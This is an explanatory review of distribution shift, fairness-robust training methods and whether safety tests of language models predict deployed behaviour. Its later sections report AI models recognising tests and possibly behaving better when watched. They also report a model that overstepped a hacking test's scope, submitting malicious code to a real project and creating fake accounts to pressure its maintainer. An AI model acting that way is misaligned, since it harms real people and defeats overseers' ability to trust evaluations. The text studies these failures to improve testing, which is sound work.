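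Past shifts can also indicate what to expect. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same social science experiments. They used the results from one site to predict the result at another, using only the characteristics of the second site's participants, such as age, sex and education. Even after they adjusted for differences in those characteristics, the actual results fell outside the 95% prediction intervals too often, partly because similar people responded differently at different sites.

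This hidden part was usually no larger than the visible part when both were in comparable units. For example, if the sites' participants differed by 0.2 standard deviations in a typical characteristic, the unexplained difference in results was usually below 0.2 standard deviations. For most of the experiments, intervals based on this rule contained the actual result about 95% of the time. Intervals that assumed the worst shift within a divergence limit also succeeded, but that assumption made them much wider, even though the researchers had used data to set the limit.

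For the hospital's miss rate of 20%, the standard deviation of a single result (missed or not) is 40 percentage points. If patients at a new site differed by 0.2 standard deviations, the rule would allow for a change of up to 8 points beyond what their visible characteristics explain. That figure is not yet reliable, because Jin and colleagues studied psychological effects, not classifiers. They also say the rule suits sites that try to follow the same procedure and differ by accident. It could fail if one site recruited students and another middle-aged people, and it offers no protection against an adversary.

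A realistic limit also doesn't help if it applies to the wrong kind of shift. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when a certified rule predicts that the answer will be reliable. In a dataset of requests to a digital assistant, requests outside the assistant's scope made up 6.25% of the evaluation data but 18.18% of the official test, so a certificate with a Λ of 2 would not have covered the change. When such requests rose to 30%, the rule's precision fell to 75%. Reweighting the data to match the new mix raised precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests.

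The results were worse under concept shift, where every density ratio calculated from the inputs can stay at 1, so the bound wrongly indicates that nothing has changed. With new labels, the system regained 91% precision at a 5% shift only by answering about half as many requests, and at a 10% shift it stopped answering altogether.

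## Does training for robustness make the claim hold?

A certificate applies to an already trained model. Developers can also change the training to try to make the model treat groups more equally or cope better with new data. People often confuse three results that can count as success: a smaller fairness gap on data like the training data, a smaller gap on data from elsewhere, and better results for the group the model serves worst. A training method can achieve any one of these without the others.

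### Whose errors count in training?

Training adjusts a model's parameters, θ, to reduce its *loss*, a number that grows as a prediction gets further from the correct answer. Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization*, minimises the average loss over all n training examples:

minimise over θ: (1/n) × Σ loss(θ, example)

A group that supplies 10% of the examples has only 10% of the weight in this average. *Resampling* gives small groups more weight. The developer either discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one, or draws examples from small groups more often during training. *Group distributionally robust optimization* (Group DRO) instead minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

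minimise over θ: maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g)

Suppose the hospital has three candidate pneumonia classifiers, group B makes up 10% of its sick patients, and the loss is the share of sick patients a classifier misses.

| | Missed in A | Missed in B | Overall average | Average with equal groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 22.5% | 40% |
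| Model 2 | 9% | 18% | 9.9% | 13.5% | 18% |
| Model 3 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Ordinary training selects model 1, resampling to equal groups selects model 2, and Group DRO selects model 3. Among 1,000 sick patients, replacing model 2 with model 3 would catch three more cases in group B but miss 54 more in group A, and the mathematics does not determine whether that is fairer.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) gave an efficient procedure for Group DRO. The procedure keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(η × loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the model on that example, scaling the update by the group's new weight, so groups with high losses gain influence.

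Group DRO often achieved little by itself on large neural networks. In one task, Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with four groups defined by hair colour and sex. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men. A large network can memorise every training image, which brings the loss close to zero in all four groups and so satisfies the objectives of both ordinary training and Group DRO. Both methods reached about 100% accuracy on the training images but only 41% on test images from the worst group. When the researchers added a strong penalty on large parameters, which prevents memorisation, worst-group accuracy rose to 87% with Group DRO but fell to 38% with ordinary training. With the penalty, average accuracy was about two points lower for Group DRO than for ordinary training.

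### When a badly served minority leaves

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, considered a service that does not know its users' groups and regularly retrains its model on data from the people who still use it. For each group,

users next round = users now × share who stay + new users

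Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups join every round, and the share of each group that leaves equals the model's error rate for that group. A group with a 10% error rate levels off at 10,000 users, and one with a 20% error rate levels off at 5,000. The second group then supplies half of the newcomers but only a third of the training data. Ordinary training therefore gives it less weight, so its error rate rises and more of its members leave.

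Starting from equal treatment does not always prevent this. In one of the paper's examples, a model must give everyone the same number, although half the users want −1 and the other half want 1. An answer of 0 gives everyone a squared error of 1, but this balance is unstable if the share of users who stay is e^(−loss). Once one group is slightly larger by chance, the average moves towards it, more of its members stay, and the imbalance grows by about 10% in the next round.

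Hashimoto and colleagues limit the damage with a version of distributionally robust optimization that needs no group labels. The developer decides how small a group to protect, for example 20% of users, and trains for the worst population within a distance wide enough to include any group of that size. In practice, this means choosing a cut-off η and minimising

average of max(loss − η, 0)²

Training ignores losses below a cut-off and squares the excess of those above it, so with a cut-off of 1, losses of 0.8, 1.5 and 3 count as 0, 0.25 and 4. A badly served group has many high losses, so it gains influence on training without anyone identifying it. The developer searches for the cut-off that gives the lowest upper bound on any such group's loss. If that bound stays low enough for people to keep using the service, no group's share of users falls below the chosen minimum, although the researchers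 concede that this condition is hard to verify in practice.

The first test of the method was a simulation with two groups of 1,000 users, with each group gaining 1,000 more per round. One simple rule classified both groups well, but the best rule for one group was right only half the time for the other. Under ordinary training, one group's accuracy collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. With the new method, that group's accuracy stayed at about 80%, and it was still 75% when the group made up only 1% of the data.

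They then built ten autocomplete systems, using both training methods and five mixtures of tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. Each of 1,000 paid participants retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects using one of the systems, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers put these answers into the formula above to simulate how the user groups would change. For African-American English, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of users who stayed from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for Standard American English.

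Nobody left a service in this experiment, and participants typed in a dialect the researchers had assigned to them. Their comments suggest that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, so the training loss did not quite measure what they cared about.

Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination. The method also conflicts with protection against corrupted data, because records with false labels produce high losses too and so gain extra influence. An adversary could also plant records that look like a neglected minority. The researchers leave open whether any method can both protect unknown groups and resist such tampering.

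### Changing the features or the inputs

*Representation methods* are designed to remove information about group or origin from a model's internal features. In one common version, a second network learns to predict a case's group or hospital from those features, while the main model learns to do its task and to make those predictions inaccurate. A simpler version, CORAL, penalises differences between hospitals in the features' averages and in how the features vary together.

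Although the version with two networks is also called adversarial, *adversarial training* usually means training on deliberately altered inputs. For each example x, a program searches for the permitted change δ that increases the loss most, and the model then learns from the altered example:

minimise over θ: average over x of the maximum over permitted δ of loss(θ, x + δ)

Group DRO minimizes the worst loss across groups of people, while adversarial training minimizes the worst loss across small changes to each input. An adversarially trained model can therefore withstand every permitted change and still perform badly for one group. The image tests by Ford and colleagues and by Taori and colleagues also give little reason to expect adversarial training to help with new patients.

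### The advantage over well-tuned ordinary training

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) gave each method the same number of attempts to find good training settings. Besides CelebA, they used Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds), MultiNLI (whether one sentence contradicts another) and CivilComments (whether an online comment is toxic). The table shows accuracy for the worst group.

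| Dataset | Ordinary training | Equal-sized groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |

Group DRO was clearly better than training on equal-sized groups only on MultiNLI. On CelebA, cutting every group down to 1,387 images discarded about 97% of the training data, yet the result was within the margin of error of Group DRO's, and training was several times faster.

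Ordinary training also did far better in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues than in earlier work. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 86%, compared with 64% in the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. It was 69% in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025), which compares methods without using group labels. This range is wider than the differences between most methods, so a new method can look impressive only because its developers tuned the ordinary model badly. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study with the same conclusion about reweighting on most real datasets.

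Group labels mattered most when choosing among trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, accuracy on the worst group fell by about 15 percentage points under both ordinary training and Group DRO. A hospital with few group labels should therefore probably use them for the data on which it compares models. Later methods build on this finding. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports better results than Group DRO with fewer labels, but an average gain of only one point over the best earlier method that used the same number of labels.

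### Results in new places

In all four of these datasets, the test groups also appear in the training data. *WILDS* also covers the harder case in which test data come from new places. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 56% to 70%, but it did no better than ordinary training on the other nine datasets. Tumour detectors were 93% accurate at the hospitals that supplied their training data. At a new hospital, accuracy was 70% with ordinary training, 68% with Group DRO and 60% with CORAL, though results varied by six to eight points between runs.

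The difference arises because Group DRO prepares a model for any mixture of the groups it was trained on, but a new hospital with different equipment is not such a mixture.

For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 networks on seven collections of images, each time holding back one type of image, such as cartoons, for the test. Average accuracy was 67.0% with ordinary training, 65.5% with Group DRO and 67.2% with CORAL, the best of the nine methods. Using labelled data from the new setting to choose among models added about two points, more than any training method did. Each method assumes that something stays the same between settings, and developers cannot check this assumption without data from the new setting.

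These comparisons measured accuracy, so they reveal little about fairness gaps, which carried over less reliably than accuracy in the Boston X-ray experiment.

The type of shift matters too. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 methods on 12 datasets and found gains for only some kinds of change in the mix of groups. They also found that improving worst-group accuracy can reduce the lowest precision. At the hospital, this could mean catching more sick patients in group B but also making more needless referrals.

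### A smaller gap or better care?

A small gap between groups can hide poor results for every group. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) therefore requires that no group's average loss be higher than under well-tuned ordinary training. In the hospital example, model 3 fails this test because it misses three times as many of group A's sick patients as model 1 does.

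In a comparison of about a dozen methods on seven image datasets, many fairness methods did not reliably beat ordinary training, whose results depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate. *Data augmentation* (training on altered copies of the images) gave the most consistent improvement, reducing fairness gaps without lowering accuracy.

The evidence for augmentation is weaker in medicine. In *Drop the shortcuts*, Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024) randomly rotated, stretched, shrank and warped chest X-rays, which made it harder for a model to recognise patients' race. But the racial gap in error rates for clinical findings fell only from 5.5 to 5.2 percentage points, and the 95% intervals (1.0 to 10.0 and 0.7 to 9.7) overlapped almost completely. Wang and colleagues also tried balanced data and adversarial removal of group information, and no method was best on every measure.

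Developers can also add entirely artificial images. *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance* (Rehman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turned the disease labels of Stanford's X-rays into captions and used them to adapt Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program. The adapted program generated about 84,000 X-rays, 6,000 for each of 14 labels, with patients' demographics specified for about a tenth of them. As the synthetic share of the training data rose from 0% to 100%, one classifier's AUROC increased from 0.911 to 0.932 and its racial gap shrank from 0.062 to 0.010.

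If this result holds up, the method improves accuracy and fairness together, but the study does not show that either gain would carry over to a new hospital. When the researchers added synthetic images to real ones, the real training and test images came from the same three collections. They did not report fairness gaps by hospital or name the test set for their main fairness comparison. The AUROCs in that comparison are about 0.90, while the same classifiers reached at most 0.86 on any of the three real collections.

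In the same comparison, one classifier trained with synthetic images had a racial gap of 0.014, against 0.054 for MedCLIP, an existing model:

| AUROC | Asian patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with synthetic images | 0.895 | 0.888 | 0.902 |
| MedCLIP | 0.958 | 0.925 | 0.904 |

Rehman and colleagues count the smaller gap as better fairness, but MedCLIP was more accurate for every group, and even its worst result was slightly better than the other classifier's best. The two models differ in more than their training images, so the table does not isolate the effect of the synthetic images.

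### Large pretrained models

Broad pretraining may have improved accuracy in new settings more than these training methods have. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that CLIP-based models have almost reached the maximum score on two of the seven image collections that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used. But according to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), CLIP's pretraining data may have included similar images, and training such a model to ignore where images come from can make it lose much of what it learned.

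Larger, more general models have not removed fairness gaps either. Tan and colleagues tested models with 4 billion to 109 billion parameters that answer questions about images. These were more accurate on average than models trained for a single task, but had comparable gaps between groups. Larger versions were only slightly fairer, if at all, and the choice of architecture or training procedure usually made more difference than size. *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025) lists staying fair when the data change as an unsolved problem for medical foundation models, and notes that the field still lacks comprehensive benchmarks for measuring their fairness.

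## Do safety tests of language models predict their behaviour in use?

People use a language model for thousands of jobs, whereas a medical classifier does only one. Many language models now also take actions, such as running programs. A developer who claims before release that a model is safe is therefore predicting its behaviour across a huge range of uses, usually from tests on a small selection of them.

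Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, give three reasons why safety tests can fail to predict a model's behaviour in use. First, coverage is narrow because testers write prompts for the failures they have thought of, so users may be the first to meet a new kind. Second, the prompts are unrepresentative because testers often choose ones that are likely to provoke bad answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 16.9% of a set of difficult prompts about violence. Among its replies to ordinary ChatGPT users, the rate for the same category was 13.7 per 100,000, about 1,200 times lower. Third, a model may recognise that someone is testing it, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and behave better than it would with real users.

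### Forecasts from past conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, studied a method called *deployment simulation* that is meant to reduce all three problems. It works as follows:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model, which is not yet public, write the next reply.
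3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list, and add any that turn up.
4. Have another language model grade every reply for each kind of misbehaviour. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the two rates.

Tests that use real conversations from past users look realistic, and nobody has to invent prompts for them. How well they forecast a model's behaviour in use still depends on the accuracy of the grader and on whether future users ask for much the same things as past users.

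The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. They excluded business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to deceiving users about tool use. The GPT-5.4 forecasts were the most demanding test because the researchers fixed them before looking at the real results, while the other forecasts were retrospective.

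The simplest question is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common with the new model. The researchers compared their method with OpenAI's existing sets of prompts that had provoked bad answers from earlier models, across nine kinds of forbidden content and three changes of model.

| Direction of change predicted correctly | Deployment simulation | Difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
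| Rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All rates | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

The main comparison, 92% for the simulation against 54% for the difficult prompts, covers only the larger changes. Three of the difficult prompts' six failures in that comparison concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any prompt, so the test could not predict a direction. Without those three cases, the simulation still did better, with nine out of ten correct against seven out of ten, but that is very few comparisons.

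Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 over 60 forecasts, measured on a logarithmic scale. The correlation can be this high even if each forecast is wrong by a factor of two or three, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and a method can score well by telling common kinds from rare ones. Reusing the old model's rates does nearly as well. For the nine kinds of forbidden content in GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.92 for the forecasts and 0.88 for GPT-5.2's rates.

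Williams and colleagues announced in advance that they would compare their GPT-5.4 forecasts with the assumption that the rates of misbehaviour would not change. The forecasts were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but their average score was no better (p = 0.66). They were closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A developer cannot know before release which rates will change. But developers most need to know about large changes, so the method can be useful even though it is no better on average.

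The planned comparison with difficult prompts favoured the simulation (p = 0.047). However, this figure includes corrections that the researchers made after seeing the results, and they do not regard it as confirmation. With the forecasts they filed before the release of GPT-5.4, the p-value was 0.13.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. Calculator hacking is also their best evidence that the method can discover new problems. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and their automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release. However, this is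 a single success with a fairly common behaviour, and they established it in hindsight.

### Changed users or an unrealistic test?

A forecast can be wrong because users' conversations have changed, or because the simulation differs from the real service. To separate the two, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 a second time on conversations from its own period of use. This gives a middle rate m, which has the right conversations but still comes from the simulation:

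actual rate / forecast = (actual rate / m) × (m / forecast)

The first factor measures the error from the test environment, and the second the error from using older conversations. These errors can offset each other, for example if the environment halves a rate and the older conversations double it.

For GPT-5.4, the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that produced replies differently from the real service, and they have since corrected it.

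This is encouraging for the method, because engineers can repair a simulation but cannot stop users from changing. But the conversations came from one company's chat service over less than a year, so the shift in users was mild. A harder test used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. Outside researchers, who cannot see a company's private conversations, could therefore use public ones to make rough forecasts.

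Models that use tools are harder to simulate, because a reply may depend on files or websites that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model access to the real ones could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They then showed a third model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. Once the simulator could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network services, it did so 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce.

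### Can models tell a test from real use?

Conventional safety tests are easy for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each type of conventional test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The cues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question. GPT-5.2 brought up being tested less often when it wasn't asked. In tests for scheming and for cheating on tasks, its written reasoning included the idea that it might be in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. In simulated deployments, every measure of test awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real use.

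Smaller models are much worse at telling test conversations from real ones. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 models with up to 32 billion parameters, all publicly available. Of these, 24 did better than chance. The best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Some were only recognising the format. When real requests looked like benchmark questions and test questions looked like casual chat, several of the higher-scoring models did no better than guessing.

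The same study tested whether such cues change behaviour by giving 35 models 200 harmful requests with different introductions. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% when the introduction warned that a grader would assess the answer, and 12.2% when it described the situation as real. If models behaved better only when they suspected a test, describing the situation as real should not have reduced compliance too. Nayan and colleagues argue that benchmark scores overstate how safely a model will behave in use. These averages do not show that, because the models complied most often with the plain benchmark requests, and describing a request as real is not the same as testing a model in real use.

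Individual models reacted very differently. A "hypothetical" introduction raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points but hardly changed the average. In another model, calling the task hypothetical lowered outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance stayed at about 11% because the model gave more ambiguous answers. Of 15 correlations between the study's measures of awareness, only one was statistically significant. A single awareness score is therefore a poor basis for deciding how much to trust a model's safety results.

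The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has studied what lets a model recognise a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) distinguish two cues, an unrealistic environment (such as tool responses that look invented) and an unusual task. They built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and gave it tasks that the Institute's own staff had given the real one. The best model could tell the imitation from the real one 62% of the time, and most did worse than chance.

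But the imitation was meant to test whether a model would sabotage research on AI safety, and models recognised those scenarios as tests. Better simulation may not solve this, because real users seldom give a model such work. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. This is less reassuring because one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised the possibility of a test in 36% of cases when it reasoned before answering. A model could also hold back unless it was confident of escaping detection.

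Making a scenario more realistic can change what it tests. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of a simulated scenario, then revised the step to look more like real use. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked to compare a simulated record with a real one, judged the simulated one more realistic 26% of the time, up from 10%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figure rose only from 2% to 7%. The figure would be 50% if the records were indistinguishable.

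The revised scenarios also matched the situations the testers intended less closely. GPT-5.5 misbehaved less in them, largely because they no longer contained the blunt provocations that had led it to take drastic steps such as emailing a regulator. Sonnet 4.6 misbehaved more, often by going along with harm hidden in routine work. The two sets of scenarios cover different dangers, so neither is simply the more accurate measurement.

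### From chat to robot control

Behaviour can also change when the model does a different kind of work. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) compared six models that accept both text and images on eleven laboratory and household tasks. Each task combines an ordinary instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, the operator asks the robot to put anything that needs cooling in the fridge, but one item is a *Salmonella* culture and the fridge is for chemicals. The model always receives the information that reveals the danger. If it declines, the operator insists up to three times without adding information. Alt counted an episode as unsafe if the model carried out the dangerous action at any point.

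| What the model did | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|
| Advised in chat on what a robot should do | 14% |
| Answered in chat as if it were the robot | 13% |
| Answered after seeing an image of the scene | 24% |
| Wrote a complete plan in robot commands | 32% |
| Gave one command at a time, with the scene described in text | 38% |
| Controlled a simulated robot arm, with camera images | 47% |

With only eleven tasks, the step from text to images is the only one that is statistically distinguishable from no change. The overall rise from 14% to 47% is much more certain because it occurred in every task.

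Three models with public parameters account for the rise. The unsafe rate rose from 2% to 80% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, from 12% to 80% for Kimi K3, and from 42% to 90% for Qwen3.8-27B. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% with no trend, and two GPT models never exceeded 10%. A robot maker who compared only the chat results would have judged DeepSeek's model safer than Claude Fable 5.2, although DeepSeek's model behaved unsafely far more often when controlling the arm.

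In 73% of unsafe episodes, the model's output identified the danger before the unsafe action. Suspicion of being tested explains little of the rise in unsafe behaviour. Where Alt could read the reasoning, it expressed this suspicion in 19% of single-answer episodes and 6% of step-by-step control episodes. DeepSeek's model was unsafe in 24% of episodes with such suspicion and 39% without it, a difference far too small to account for a jump from 2% to 80%. Alt suggests that developers' safety training covers conversations much better than robot control, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

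A test can also miss failures by stopping too early. With step-by-step control, Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original dangerous instruction in 2 of 220 episodes, but complied in 54 more after the operator insisted. The two GPT models never complied when the operator insisted, but they left about a fifth to a quarter of the harmless tasks unfinished, so their low unsafe rates came with some loss of usefulness.

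More realistic conditions did not make every task more dangerous. Models told to light a candle beneath a curtain did so in 57 of 60 episodes when they saw a photograph, but in only 14 of 60 when a text description gave the height of the curtain above the wick. Testing them in one format would not have predicted their behaviour in the other.

### An incident replayed

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could hack into a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and they ran the model without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project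 and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation.

That reasoning raises the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. The usual worry is that a model may behave better than it would in use if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, which makes the test too optimistic. But a model that merely thinks its surroundings are simulated may behave worse, because it expects no real harm, and the test may then be too pessimistic. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated responses and no internet access to find out whether such a belief explained the attack.

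The researchers started from the point in the long task where the model was about to submit the malicious code, using the summary of earlier work that it had relied on. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and that the model was on the real internet. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

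After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when left to continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. An explicit section forbidding the attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples, though with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. An instruction from the user might also have had more effect than a line in a summary.

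So a mistaken belief that the target was simulated cannot be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish its task. For example, the model took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated rather than a real person.

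Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that an attack would cause real harm. These six included models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In SayDo, however, those companies' models showed no measurable rise from chat to robot control. The length and difficulty of the hacking task may explain the difference, but no experiment has compared the two settings directly. Whatever the explanation, a model's answers to questions about right and wrong are weak evidence of what it will do in the middle of a long task.

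The researchers then created 100 new simulated scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%. Three later Anthropic models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, but they were also much more likely to recognise that the scenario tested their conduct. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs. The later models' lower rates could therefore reflect better behaviour, better detection of tests, or both. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool responses were fabricated, which may have made it more willing to deliver the code, so its result is also unclear.

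Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model writes that nothing is real. In the July incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the people involved were not real when they were.

### Other languages and groups of users

Unlike a test written only in English, deployment simulation includes other languages in the proportions people use them, but a single rate for all users can hide a failure in one language. Suppose that 1% of conversations are in a certain language and that harmful replies are ten times as common in that language as in others. The overall rate rises by only 9%, far too little to notice when forecasts are typically wrong by a factor of 1.75.

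Separate forecasts for each language require much more data. If 14 in every 100,000 replies are harmful, a sample of 700,000 contains about 98 harmful replies, but only about one in a language that makes up 1% of use. Testers would need extra conversations in that language and a grader that works as well in it as in other languages.

Fairness is even harder to predict because it depends on a comparison between groups. If the forecast for each group can be wrong by a factor of 1.75 in either direction, the ratio between two groups can be wrong by a factor of up to 1.75², or about three. Even if the forecasts for two groups are equal, one group could receive about three times as many harmful replies as the other. The real error may be smaller, because simulation faults that affect both groups equally cancel out in the ratio.

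Williams and colleagues forecast how common misbehaviour is, not whom it affects, so their results do not settle whether a fairness finding for a language model holds in another language or setting. There is little reason to assume that it does, because fairness results have changed even when the users and the language stayed the same. In the tests described earlier, gender stereotypes varied among language models that differed only in their random seeds, and one model's fairness verdict changed with the computer's number format. A developer who wants to claim fairness in several languages needs to measure it in each one.

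### Why stress tests are still necessary

A representative sample contains few rare events. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. By the rule of three, a 95% chance would take about 30 million. A service that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures each day. The check after GPT-5.4's release covered about 700,000 replies. It could rule out only new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming the search would catch anything that appeared at least ten times.

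Testers can do much better by looking where the danger is. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 concerns a dangerous subject, and that the model fails in one in 1,000 of those. The overall failure rate is

1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million

A tester who uses only conversations on that subject needs about 3,000 of them, instead of 30 million, for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The tester still needs ordinary conversations to estimate how common the subject is. Multiplying that proportion by the failure rate on the subject gives the rate in use. Williams and colleagues suggest this targeted sampling for future versions of their method, and they consider it necessary to supplement their method with tests aimed at rare, severe harm.

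The calculation works only if testers know which subjects are dangerous and the mix of conversations stays roughly the same. It fails against someone who keeps trying until an attack succeeds, because that person can repeat a rare kind of conversation as often as they like. Testers also can't use old conversations to learn what a model will do with abilities that earlier models lacked. For example, no sample of ordinary ChatGPT conversations would have shown how Mythos 5 behaves when it has a hacking task, open internet access and no safeguards.

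## What if the grader of a safety test is wrong?

A safety test of a language model can produce more answers than people have time to read, so testers usually have another language model, the *judge*, label each answer as harmful or harmless. The judge's label is a proxy for the label a careful person would give, much as an arrest is a proxy for an offence in a fairness audit. Unlike unrecorded offences, the answers are available to check, so people can label a sample of them and estimate how often the judge is wrong.

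### Correcting the count

Two rates describe a judge's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless answers that it passes. Some flags fall on harmful answers and some on harmless ones, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

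*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) credits this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is using an imperfect screening test.

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 100 of 1,000 answers as harmful. The observed rate is 10%, but the true rate is 0.05/0.85, or about 5.9%. About 59 answers are harmful, and the judge catches 53 of them. The other 47 flags are false alarms. Now suppose a new model writes in a style that lowers the judge's specificity to 0.90. The judge would then flag 10% of the answers even if all of them were harmless.

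| True rate when the judge flags 10% | Sensitivity 0.9 | Sensitivity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity 0.99 | 10.1% | 15.3% |
| Specificity 0.95 | 5.9% | 9.1% |
| Specificity 0.90 | 0% | 0% |

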